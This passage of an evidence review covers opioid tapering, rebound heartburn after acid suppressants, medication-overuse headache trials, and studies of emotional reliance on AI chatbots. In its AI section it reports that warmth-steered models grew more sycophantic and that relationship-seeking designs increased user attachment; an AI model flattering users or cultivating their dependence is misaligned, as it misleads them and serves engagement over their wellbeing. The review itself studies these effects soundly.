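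Ordinary withdrawal should have faded by the second year, so if tapering caused the harm, something else must have prolonged it. The pain may have returned, or patients may have lost their doctor, since CDC (2022) cites evidence that care often ends altogether after tapering. Some may have turned to illegal opioids. Patients also lose tolerance when they taper, so a dose that was once routine can stop their breathing.

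Not every study found harm. In the 2022 comparison of tapering with abrupt stopping, which covered almost 200,000 people without signs of misuse, people whose doses were tapered had slightly more overdoses and suicides than those on a stable dose, but people who stopped abruptly did not have significantly more. Abrupt stopping is unlikely to be safer than tapering, so either the abrupt group was too small to show a difference or the two groups differed in ways the records didn't capture. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, a Canadian study, found no link between tapering and overdose in people without opioid use disorder. About 70% of its patients took less than 50 mg a day, too little to qualify for Agnoli's study.

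*Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* (2025) even found fewer overdoses among patients whose doctors began to taper within three months after they reached long-term, high-dose use. These patients had far less time to adapt than people who had taken a stable dose for years. The CDC also cites a study in which stopping was riskier for people who had taken opioids longer. Tapering is probably fairly safe early on and at low doses, and more dangerous the longer a patient has taken a high dose, but no randomised trial has tested this.

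American officials began warning against abrupt cuts before most of this evidence appeared. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration told doctors not to stop opioids suddenly in physically dependent patients, and the Department of Health and Human Services recommended reducing doses gradually with careful monitoring. The CDC's 2022 guideline dropped the specific dose limits from its main recommendations. It acknowledges that stopping long-term, high-dose treatment has been followed by mental health crises, overdoses and deaths, and it advises against stopping abruptly except in life-threatening situations. For people who have taken opioids for a year or more, it suggests that cuts of 10% a month or less will be easier to tolerate than faster ones.

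### The I-WOTCH trial

*Reducing Opioid Use for Chronic Pain With a Group-Based Intervention* (Sandhu, Booth and colleagues, 2023) reports on I-WOTCH, a British trial in which patients chose to taper and got a good deal of help. The trial recruited 608 adults with chronic pain, most of whom had taken opioids for more than five years. The median dose was equivalent to 46 mg of morphine a day.

Half of the participants continued their usual care and got a self-help guide and a relaxation CD. The others were also invited to three day-long group meetings, led by a nurse and a person with chronic pain who had experience of tapering. At the meetings, participants learned about opioids and withdrawal, and practised ways to manage pain such as relaxation, mindfulness and distraction. Each participant then had individual sessions and phone calls with the nurse, and they agreed on a taper together.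 The whole programme took about 17 hours over 8 to 10 weeks.

After a year, 29% of those offered the programme had stopped taking opioids, compared with 7% in usual care, and 57% had at least halved their dose, compared with 27%. Pain interfered with daily life about equally in both groups. The margin of error was narrow enough to rule out a difference that would matter to patients, at least among those who answered.

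More than a quarter of participants did not provide data at the end. If all of them were still taking opioids, the success rates would fall to 21% and 5%, still a large difference. Participants reported their own opioid use, without blood or urine tests, and those who had been through the programme may have been more reluctant to admit they were still taking the drug. The two groups had similar withdrawal symptoms, but the first questionnaire came after four months, when the worst may have been over.

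The tapers carried some risk. In the programme, 25 people had serious medical events, compared with 16 in usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers judged that four of the events in the programme group were possibly or probably related to the trial, including a suicide attempt by overdose.

### Consent, pace, support and other treatment

A slower pace alone probably doesn't explain the better results in I-WOTCH, because the programme's standard taper was not slow. Patients cut 10% of their starting dose every week until they reached 30% of it, and then 10% of what remained each week. Someone on 50 mg would be down to 15 mg after seven weeks, whereas cuts of 10% of the starting dose a month would take seven months. In the American records from 2008 to 2017, about four in five tapers never went faster than 10% a week. The I-WOTCH nurses could adapt the plan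 to each person, so actual tapers may have been slower than the standard one.

Consent is a more likely explanation. Nobody in I-WOTCH had to reduce their opioids, and patients helped set the plan. *'It was a joint plan we worked out together'* (Nichols, Abraham and colleagues, 2023) takes its title from its interviews with patients and staff. Patients who agree to a cut can prepare for it and ask for a pause, but if a doctor imposes it, they may have nobody to turn to when it goes badly. However, volunteers also differ from other patients, and only about one in nine of the 20,900 people the researchers approached expressed interest.

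Support also seems to matter, and some kinds work better than others. Sandhu and colleagues cite a trial of 250 people in which 35% of those offered a mindfulness-based programme halved their opioid dose, compared with 16% of those in an ordinary support group. They also cite four small trials of mindfulness and similar methods that did not explicitly aim to reduce opioid use, and none found a significant effect on it. Patients may need both another way to cope with pain and a definite plan to take less of the drug. I-WOTCH offered the two together, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed.

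I-WOTCH can be compared only roughly with the American studies, because the patients differed in dose and in how they came to taper. A third of those in I-WOTCH took less than 30 mg a day. The trial also doesn't show how to treat patients who want to stay on opioids, and Fox (2023), in *Multicomponent intervention to reduce opioid pain medication dosage may be effective*, warns against applying its results to them. Beth Darnall, a pain researcher at Stanford University whom Tracy interviewed, thinks that some patients do well on opioids and should not taper unless they want to. She would also let doctors restore the old dose if a voluntary taper shows that the patient needs it for pain, which a strict dose limit would not allow.

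## Acid suppressants and headache drugs: treatments that cause the symptom they treat

Doctors gave benzodiazepines, antidepressants and opioids to people who already felt ill, so if patients felt worse after stopping, the original illness could always have been the cause. A clearer test is to give a drug to people who have never had the complaint it treats, then withdraw it without telling them when. Researchers have done this with proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, and many healthy people got heartburn after the drug stopped. Frequent use of painkillers also seems to make headaches more frequent, but this is much harder to test, and doctors still disagree about whether patients have to stop taking them.

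### Heartburn in healthy volunteers

Proton pump inhibitors, such as omeprazole and esomeprazole, date from the 1980s. They work very well for ulcers and for acid reflux, in which stomach acid rises into the gullet. McColl and Gillen (2009) report in *Evidence That Proton-Pump Inhibitor Therapy Induces the Symptoms* that about 5% of people in the developed world were taking one by 2009. In Denmark, use rose sevenfold between 1993 and 2007. The number of people starting the drugs was stable by then, but more and more people stayed on them. Up to a third of those who started kept renewing their prescriptions for no obvious medical reason.

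*Proton-Pump Inhibitor Therapy Induces Acid-Related Symptoms in Healthy Volunteers* (Reimer, Sondergaard and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the drugs themselves were part of the reason. The 120 participants had no history of troublesome heartburn, acid regurgitation or dyspepsia (discomfort in the upper abdomen). Half took 40 mg of esomeprazole a day for eight weeks, then placebo for four. The others took placebo for all 12 weeks. Everyone filled in a weekly questionnaire, and nobody knew who was taking the drug or when it stopped.

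| Volunteers with acid symptoms | After esomeprazole | Placebo throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Second week after the drug stopped | 22% | 7% |
| Third week | 22% | 5% |
| Fourth week | 21% | 2% |
| At any time in the four weeks | 44% | 15% |

Eight weeks of treatment therefore caused acid symptoms in about three in ten people who would otherwise have had none. The symptoms were mild to moderate, and the difference in average scores was small. But a fifth of the esomeprazole group still had symptoms in the last week, so the trial ended too early to show how long the symptoms last.

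In 2010, Niklasson and colleagues published a smaller Swedish trial with a similar result after only four weeks of treatment. NEJM Clinician reports that 48 volunteers took either placebo or pantoprazole, another drug of the same type. A week after treatment ended, 44% of the pantoprazole group had dyspepsia, compared with 9% of the placebo group.

A British trial in 2017 found no such effect after four weeks of esomeprazole. Namikawa and Björnsson (2024), in *Rebound Acid Hypersecretion after Withdrawal of Long-Term Proton Pump Inhibitor (PPI) Treatment*, suggest that two weeks of follow-up, as in that trial, may be too short to catch all the symptoms. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Swedish volunteers had symptoms within one week. Four weeks of treatment may be close to the minimum that causes rebound, because the studies they reviewed of two weeks or less found none, while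 the Danish volunteers, who were treated for twice as long as the British ones, clearly had it.

### How blocking acid leads to more acid

The stomach normally controls its acidity through a hormone called gastrin. After a meal, gastrin prompts certain cells in the stomach lining to release histamine, which prompts other cells to pump out acid. Once the stomach is acidic enough, the acid lowers gastrin levels again.

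A proton pump inhibitor blocks the stomach's acid pumps, so the acid that would normally restrain gastrin is missing. Gastrin stays high for as long as the person takes the drug, and over weeks it makes the histamine-releasing cells multiply. The extra cells have little effect while the pumps are blocked. But when the person stops the drug, the pumps recover within days while the extra cells remain, so the stomach makes more acid than it did before treatment.

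Researchers have measured this excess directly, though only in small groups. In a Norwegian study of nine patients with reflux, the stomach's capacity to make acid was 50% higher two weeks after a three-month course of omeprazole than before it. In seven patients who had taken the drugs for over a year, the excess lasted more than 8 weeks but less than 26. A British study found the excess only in people without *Helicobacter pylori*, a common stomach infection that can reduce acid production.

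Neither volunteer trial measured acid, so the evidence linking excess acid to the volunteers' heartburn is indirect. However, the timing of symptoms in the Danish trial is consistent with that link. By the final week, gastrin was back to normal, but a blood marker of the histamine-releasing cells and the rate of symptoms were both still raised.

### What the volunteer design rules out

Relapse can't explain these results because the volunteers had no earlier illness that could return. Expectation probably doesn't explain them either, since the volunteers didn't know when the drug had stopped. The placebo group shows how many people get heartburn in an ordinary month. Its symptoms were scattered across all 12 weeks, while the additional symptoms in the esomeprazole group came after the switch.

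A weakness of this design is that healthy volunteers are not the people who normally take the drug. A patient with reflux who stops may have rebound symptoms and a return of the original reflux at the same time. Reimer and colleagues thought that rebound could matter even more in such patients, but no good study has separated it from returning reflux. In one trial of people who had taken proton pump inhibitors for five years on average, 73% did not manage to stop. Most of them had reflux symptoms at the outset, so many probably still needed treatment. *Approaches to Deprescribing Proton Pump Inhibitors in Clinical Practice* reports that in three randomised trials comparing stopping with daily treatment, symptoms returned in 20 to 68% of those who stopped.

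The volunteer results are most worrying for patients who never had an acid problem. Doctors often prescribe a proton pump inhibitor for vague stomach discomfort to see whether it helps. If acid was not the cause, the drug probably does little, but when the patient stops after two months, he gets real heartburn, perhaps for the first time. He now has a good reason to restart a drug he didn't need. McColl and Gillen thought this kind of prescribing was probably "creating the disease the drugs are designed to treat". They recommended limiting these trials to one or two weeks and warning patients about rebound.

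Tapering has not clearly helped. One trial found that patients who tapered over three weeks were as likely to restart as those who stopped at once, which is unsurprising if the excess acid can last more than eight weeks. Explaining the rebound and treating it may work better. Namikawa and Björnsson describe a programme in which nurses gave patients a 20-minute talk about coming off the drugs and supplied an alginate, which forms a physical barrier against reflux. A year later, about 40% of the 6,249 patients had stopped and another 35% were taking less. The programme had no randomised comparison group, so some of these patients might have stopped or cut down without it.

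### When painkillers may cause headaches

Under the current international definition, a person has medication-overuse headache if they already had a headache disorder, now have headaches on 15 or more days a month, and have overused headache medicine for at least three months (Melchior, Carlsen and Jensen, 2026, *Medication-overuse headache*). The threshold for overuse is 10 days a month for opioids, combination painkillers and triptans (a class of migraine drugs), and 15 days for simple painkillers such as ibuprofen (Caronna, Gallardo and colleagues, 2018, *OnabotulinumtoxinA*). Someone with headaches on 18 days a month who takes a triptan on 12 of them would therefore meet the definition after three months, but would not if she took ibuprofen on those 12 days instead.

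About 1 to 2% of people have medication overuse headache. The usual explanation is that frequent doses make the brain's pain pathways more sensitive, so headaches come more easily and the person takes more painkillers. But counting the days on which someone takes painkillers can't show whether the frequent use or the worsening headaches came first. A woman whose migraines have worsened for some other reason will also take more tablets and cross the diagnostic threshold. Scher, Rizzoli and Loder (2017), in *Medication overuse headache*, argue that the evidence for a causal link is weak, and that doctors should see frequent painkiller use as a sign of poorly controlled headaches and not always as their cause.

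Giving painkillers to healthy volunteers would probably not show whether the drugs cause chronic headaches. According to *Critical reflections on medication overuse headache in patients with migraine* (Chiarugi and Buonvicino, 2025), overuse makes headaches chronic only in people predisposed to migraine, for reasons nobody has identified. The volunteers might therefore take the tablets for months and feel fine, even if the same tablets harm people with migraine.

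Animal experiments come closer to the volunteer design. Messina (2026) describes one in which six injections of the triptan sumatriptan, one every other day, made animals abnormally sensitive to touch. Two weeks after the last dose, they still overreacted to a chemical that triggers migraine. This supports the theory that the drugs can cause lasting sensitivity, but touch sensitivity in an animal is very different from a headache in a person.

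### Whether patients need to stop the painkillers

If painkillers are causing the headaches, people who stop taking them should improve more than people who receive the same care but keep taking them. Two randomised trials made this comparison.

*Comparison of 3 Treatment Strategies for Medication Overuse Headache* (2020) reports on 120 patients at a Danish headache centre. The first group started a preventive medicine, taken regularly to make headaches less frequent, and stopped all painkillers for two months. The second group took a preventive without having to stop painkillers. The third stopped painkillers and could add a preventive after two months. The table covers the 102 people who completed six months.

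| After six months | Stop and preventive | Preventive only | Stop, preventive later if wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in headache days per month | 12.3 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| No longer had chronic headache | 74% | 60% | 42% |
| No longer had medication-overuse headache | 97% | 74% | 89% |

The differences between the groups in the main outcome, the fall in headache days, could be due to chance. The combined treatment did better on the other two measures, so the researchers recommended it. The last row should be read with care, however, because patients can lose the diagnosis simply by taking fewer painkillers. In the third group, 32 of 36 people no longer had medication-overuse headache, but only 15 no longer had chronic headache. At least 17 people therefore lost the diagnosis but still had headaches on about half of all days or more.

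The American MOTS trial of 2022 was six times as large. PCORI's *Results Summary* reports that 720 adults with chronic migraine and medication overuse all received a preventive medicine. Half also switched from the drug they were overusing to a different kind, which they could take on no more than two days a week. The others kept taking their usual drug as often as they liked. At the start, patients had moderate or severe headaches on 12.8 days out of 28. By weeks 9 to 12, this had fallen to 9.3 days among those who switched and 9.1 among those who didn't. Those who switched took painkillers on fewer days, but switching made no measurable difference to their quality of life or disability.

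The Danish results support stopping the painkillers and starting a preventive at the same time, while the American results support using a preventive without stopping the painkillers, at least for reducing headaches over three months. But the two trials are consistent on headache days, since neither found a significant benefit from stopping when everyone took a preventive. The Danish groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed a real difference of two or three days a month.

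The trials also tested different things. MOTS patients who switched could still take a painkiller twice a week, and Rocha-Filho (2025) objects in *Calcitonin gene-related peptide monoclonal antibodies and medication-overuse headache* that cutting down is not the same as stopping. Some evidence supports him. In *Complete detoxification is the most effective treatment of medication-overuse headache*, Carlsen, Munksgaard and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 72 patients to two months with either no painkillers or painkillers on up to two days a week. Six months after the start, headache days had fallen by 46% in the group that stopped and 22% in the group that cut down.

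Stopping completely also seems to have been easier. Messina reports that only 9% of those who stopped found it very difficult or impossible to end their overuse, compared with 68% of those who were allowed the drugs two days a week. Stopping benzodiazepines at once can cause seizures, but withdrawal from headache drugs typically lasts only 2 to 10 days and mostly involves worse headaches, nausea and poor sleep. A complete ban may also spare people from deciding whether to take a tablet each time a headache starts.

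The case for not insisting on withdrawal has grown stronger with newer preventive drugs, which are antibodies against CGRP, a molecule involved in migraine, or against its receptor. *Eptinezumab With Patient Education for Chronic Migraine and Medication-Overuse Headache* (2026) reports a trial in which 608 people got brief advice about medication overuse plus an infusion of an antibody or placebo. In the first four weeks, monthly migraine days fell by 6.9 with the antibody and 3.7 with placebo. Carvalho (2025), in *Calcitonin gene-related peptide monoclonal antibodies and medication overuse headache*, argues that patients on these drugs cut down on painkillers on their own as their migraines fade, so forcing them to stop first only prolongs their suffering. Rocha-Filho replies that 40 to 65% of overusers in the antibody trials were still overusing painkillers afterwards, and might have improved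 more if they had stopped.

Patients probably don't need to stop their painkillers before starting a preventive, and making them wait seems hard to justify. It is still uncertain whether stopping painkillers completely adds much to a good preventive. A trial as large as MOTS in which half the patients took no painkillers for two months would come closest to answering this. Even with treatment, many patients continue to have frequent headaches. In *Treatment of medication overuse headache*, Carlsen, Rouw and colleagues (2021) followed up the patients from the 2020 trial after a year. Average headache days had fallen from 24.6 to 15.0 a month, which is still a headache every second day.

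### Dependence without craving

Researchers disagree about whether people crave headache drugs. Messina reports craving in more than half of patients with medication-overuse headache, often with a fear of the next attack that leads them to take a tablet before any pain begins. Chiarugi and Buonvicino hold that overuse follows from the need for pain relief and involves no compulsion. Both could be partly right, since a person who dreads a migraine at work may badly want a tablet without enjoying it.

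Acid suppressants are a much clearer case of dependence without craving. The volunteers in the Danish trial did not know whether they had been taking esomeprazole or when it had stopped, so they could hardly have craved it. They still got heartburn, and some took antacids for it.

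## Trials and long-term studies of emotional reliance on AI

In the heartburn trials, researchers gave healthy people a drug for a few weeks, then withdrew it and recorded what happened. Researchers have begun to run comparable trials with AI, in which ordinary adults talk to a chatbot almost every day for several weeks. These trials can show whether repeated use makes people want the AI more and whether it helps them. They show much less about the effects of stopping, because researchers generally take the last measurements on the day the conversations end.

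The most detailed study is a trial by Kirk and colleagues, which ran in Britain in the spring of 2025. The researchers assigned 2,028 people to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomized how strongly each person's AI sought a relationship, whether the conversations were about personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the AI remembered earlier sessions. Memory made little difference. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

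### Setting the dose

The usual way to give a chatbot a personality is to write it an instruction, such as "be warm and friendly". This is imprecise, and users can often undo it by asking for a different manner. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal activity instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. From these they trained an extra list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding the vector at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely:

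steered activity = ordinary activity + λ × steering vector

The trial used five values of the number λ (lambda) as doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the open model Llama 3.1 behaved as it normally does. At 1, it was warm and sociable, simulated emotion and talked as if it had lived a life. At −1, it was cold and formal. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how warm and personal the model seemed rose steadily with the dose.

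The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same behaviour. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, so the trial's dose range includes levels found in ordinary products.

Increasing the dose of warmth also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. It scored 37% on tests of sycophancy at a dose of −1.5 and 89% at 1.5. People with a warmer AI therefore probably also had one that agreed with them more, and the trial can't show whether they became attached to the warmth or the agreement.

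### Falling appeal and rising sadness

Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate how engaging and likeable the AI was after every conversation, on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking AI (any dose above zero) 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI (any dose below zero). By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

The narrowing gap between ratings of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI resembles tolerance, but only part of it is a loss of effect. Ratings of relationship-seeking AI fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points out of 100 over the month-long trial. Ratings of relationship-avoiding AI rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 points, so this rise accounted for more than half of the narrowing. The 3-point fall is also small compared with the loss among the insomnia patients, whose sedative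 lost about 40% of its benefit in a week.

The main measure of wanting was sadness at parting. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking AI. Their sense that the AI understood them declined over the same period. The table shows how the two kinds of AI differed. The first four rows are averages over the month, and the others were measured at the end.

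| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness at parting (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (could be chance) |

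Appeal and attachment both peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5. People liked the most intense version less and were less attached to it, perhaps because a machine that claims too many feelings is off-putting. A higher dose of a drug usually makes dependence more likely, but AI users may be partly protected by their dislike of an excessive dose. They don't have that protection at the moderate dose. A company that gave users the personality they rated highest would end up near the dose that produced the most attachment.

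The last two rows of the table report scores that combine standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties. Using relationship-seeking AI for a month did not detectably change either score. People felt slightly better right after talking to it, but this advantage shrank over the month.

People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This difference may reflect a benefit from political conversations rather than harm from personal ones, since the personal group was no worse off than people who had only one session, while the political group was slightly better off. But participants were not randomly assigned to the studies, so this evidence is only suggestive.

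Because reporting sadness on a questionnaire takes little effort, the researchers added a test that took up participants' time. At the end, they announced that the servers would shut down, and participants could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately for the same pay. Of those asked, 44% said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. However, participants did not say goodbye to relationship-seeking AI significantly more often overall than to relationship-avoiding AI, because they also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version, probably in part out of politeness.

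### One additional case for every 23 people

Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant, one for how likeable and engaging the AI seemed and one for sadness at parting, because averages across participants can't show whether liking and wanting diverged in the same person. They then sorted participants into four groups by the direction of the two trends.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
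|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe falling liking combined with rising sadness, a pattern seen in 23.0% of participants, as a signal of dependency formation. They found that relationship-seeking AI made this pattern more common, with an odds ratio of 1.28 and a number needed to harm of 23, meaning one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 exposed to such AI.

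Odds ratios are easier to judge as percentages. If 21 of every 100 people with relationship-avoiding AI show the pattern, their odds are 21 to 79, or 0.27. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.28 gives odds of 0.34, and dividing 0.34 by 1.34 gives a share of about 25.4%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or about one person in 23. The same method works for the other comparisons.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Share with the pattern | Number needed to harm |
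|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI | 1.28 | About 25% or 21% | 23 |
| Emotional or political topics | 1.27 | About 25% or 21% | 23 |
| Emotional talk with relationship-seeking AI, or political talk with relationship-avoiding AI | 1.70 | About 27% or 18% | 11 |

The number 11 is probably the most relevant to people who use AI for comfort, since they talk about their feelings with a friendly AI. But the comparison is with people who debated policy with a cold AI, so it does not mean that one in 11 people who start having emotional conversations with AI will become dependent, or that those who do would have avoided it by abstaining.

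A group with no AI could not have provided the missing comparison, because its members would have had no conversations to feel sad about losing. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effects of a model's design than about the effects of using AI at all. It shows that a developer who makes a model warmer can expect users to become somewhat more attached to it, with no measurable gain in their health over a month.

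The pattern is also weak evidence that any individual is dependent. It reflects only the direction of the trends, so a person whose liking for the AI fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as one who grew desperate for an AI he had come to dislike. A person could also fit the pattern without finding it hard to stop using the AI.

The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, which further complicates its interpretation. If a woman rates her sadness at 40 for three weeks and at 60 in the fourth, a straight line fitted to her answers rises by 6 points a week, even though nothing changed until the end. In the first three weeks the Friday question was about a weekend without the AI, and in the fourth it was about losing the AI for good. Her last answer may measure her feelings about that loss well, but it doesn't show that her attachment had been growing for a month.

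Liking and wanting also moved together more often than they diverged. Sadness rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%. If the two changes had been unrelated, about 28% of participants would have shown both, but only 23% did. Relationship-seeking AI may still have caused liking and wanting to diverge in some people, but it can't explain all of the 23%, since unrelated changes would have produced a group at least that large.

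The researchers tested only for an increase in the pattern, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. With an ordinary two-sided test, the result for relationship-seeking AI alone would have been borderline at the usual significance threshold. The evidence for the combined exposure is considerably stronger.

The trial provides credible evidence that warmth and emotional topics increase attachment to AI, at least slightly. Its evidence that liking and wanting diverge is more tentative. For comparison, the Danish heartburn trial found a number needed to harm between three and four, and it measured an actual symptom after participants had stopped taking the drug.

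### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published in 2025, gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. According to OpenAI, the outcomes were loneliness, social contact with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of AI.

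The randomised comparisons showed no significant effect of voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. Participants were on average slightly less lonely at the end than at the start. But there was no group without a chatbot, and people who join a study at a lonely moment often feel better a month later, so the participants might have become less lonely anyway.

In every group, participants who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. This result attracted the most attention, but it did not come from the randomised comparisons, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT.

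Heavy use may have caused some of this, but distress may equally have caused the heavy use. The analysis adjusted for people's starting scores, which helps only with problems they already had. Suppose a man falls out with his closest friend in the second week, then talks to ChatGPT for half an hour every evening and ends the month lonelier than his starting score would predict. He would add to the correlation between heavy use and loneliness even if the conversations had comforted him. The same problem arose with patients who became ill around the time a doctor cut their opioids.

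Average use was also only about five minutes a day, so the trial offers little information about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. To measure the effects of heavy use, researchers would have to assign some people to use the chatbot much longer than others.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, did find a difference between the randomised groups. They differed in whether participants said they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI, which they were asked at the start and end of the trial.

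| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Anything | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

Because the topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations themselves most likely caused the difference. Shi and colleagues argue that people often start using AI for support by accident, for instance when a worker who wants help with a tense email starts to complain about the colleague who will receive it. A good response then makes them more likely to bring the next problem to the AI and less likely to take it to a friend.

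This shift in preference could be an early stage of displacement, but it isn't yet a change in behaviour. It may also be reasonable, since someone who has never discussed a private worry with an AI may underestimate how useful that can be, and thirty conversations would correct the error. The shift would be more worrying if it continued after the AI had stopped helping, or if people began to lose friends because of it, but the trial measured neither.

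### Evidence that AI relieves loneliness

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence of benefit in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, they measured participants' loneliness before and after a single session of talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. Talking to the AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. People had underestimated how much the AI companion would help.

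In a further experiment, participants used an AI companion for seven days, and it relieved their loneliness throughout. To find out why, De Freitas and colleagues compared an empathetic companion with an ordinary assistant that showed no empathy and with a very limited chatbot. The quality of the conversation mattered, but feeling heard seemed to matter more.

This relief is probably real, and a lonely person would understandably value it, but it can recur without any lasting improvement. Someone might score 60 for loneliness every evening, drop to 50 after talking to an AI, and be back at 60 the next evening. A study that measured loneliness before and after each conversation would record seven improvements in a week, while one that compared the starting scores on the first and last evenings would find no change.

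Trials that look for lasting change have had mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people who used a companion chatbot did not differ significantly overall from a control group in loneliness, social health or relationships. Those who saw the chatbot as more human reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends, but the study did not randomly assign this perception, so the chatbot may not have caused those effects.

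Texting another person may relieve loneliness better than talking to a chatbot. Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues compared a highly supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human peer whom participants texted every day. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the peer reduced loneliness over time. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, notes that the comparison may have been unfair because the human pairs had met briefly in person first, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

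*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness-oriented AI companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not get the app. Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, has shown greater clinical promise. Its users' symptoms fell by a clinically significant amount, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. Over 30 days, they received daily prompts to talk to the chatbot and used it on 24 days on average.

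These results make it hard to argue that AI support is worthless. The general-purpose model in the British trial may have done so little for its users because it followed no treatment plan and most of them were not patients. But Therabot's users still had access to it for four weeks after the prompts ended, and they were last tested at the end of those four weeks. Like short antidepressant trials, the study therefore shows benefit during treatment but not how people do after stopping.

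### What year-long surveys can show

Four weeks is a short time to become dependent on a relationship, and the longer studies are all surveys of people who chose how much to use AI. The largest, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's 2026 paper *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Participants lived in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

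Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys show what came first. If people talk to chatbots more in spring and become lonelier by summer, their loneliness in summer can't have caused the conversations in spring. Folk and Dunn looked for links in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness, and their results depended on how they measured loneliness.

| Measure | Did more chatbot use predict a later change? | Did the feeling predict later chatbot use? |
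|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes, people became lonelier | Not part of the main reported result |
| Broader, more stable measure of social connection | No significant effect | Yes, less connected people used chatbots more |

Loneliness and chatbot use plausibly increase each other. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, feel better for an hour, and end up lonelier because the conversations replace phone calls. But the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier comes from a single question, and the broader measure did not confirm it. The single question may detect short-lived feelings that the broader measure misses, or it may be less reliable.

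The order of events also doesn't establish the cause. If a woman's marriage begins to fail in March, she may start to confide in a chatbot in April and feel much more isolated by July. The survey would record chatbot use followed by loneliness, even though the failing marriage caused both. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, and PsyPost adds that all the data were self-reported.

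*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. These users are closer to the group in which one would expect dependence. The 1,182 participants were American adults who had used the app for more than a month, and about half had used it for over a year. A second survey followed roughly 12 months later.

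People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and were also more likely to have begun using it for company and to tell it personal things. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using the app within a year without any programme to help them, though the survey doesn't show how hard they found it. Heavy users were less likely to have stopped. People who used the app mainly for companionship at the start were as likely to stop as others, which is some evidence against companionship being especially hard to give up.

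Zhang and colleagues also found that people who were still heavily engaged after a year had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. They think that heavy engagement displaces time with others, and that this loss of company lowers well-being.

The timing of the measurements makes this hard to establish. The researchers asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether heavy users saw their friends less than they had a year earlier or had always seen little of them. They also measured current chatbot use and well-being in that survey, so unhappiness might have led people to withdraw from their friends and keep using the app.

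Even if the interpretation is right, the estimated effect is too small for anyone to notice. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a well-being loss of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The average could hide a few people who withdrew almost completely, and a survey of this size would have trouble detecting them.

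The study may also have lost some of the heavy users who mattered most to its question. Only 37% of the original participants returned, mostly because about 60% had left the recruitment platform. Those who used the app most intensively at the start were less likely to return, as were those with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show what happened to heavy users who dropped out for reasons the first survey didn't cover.

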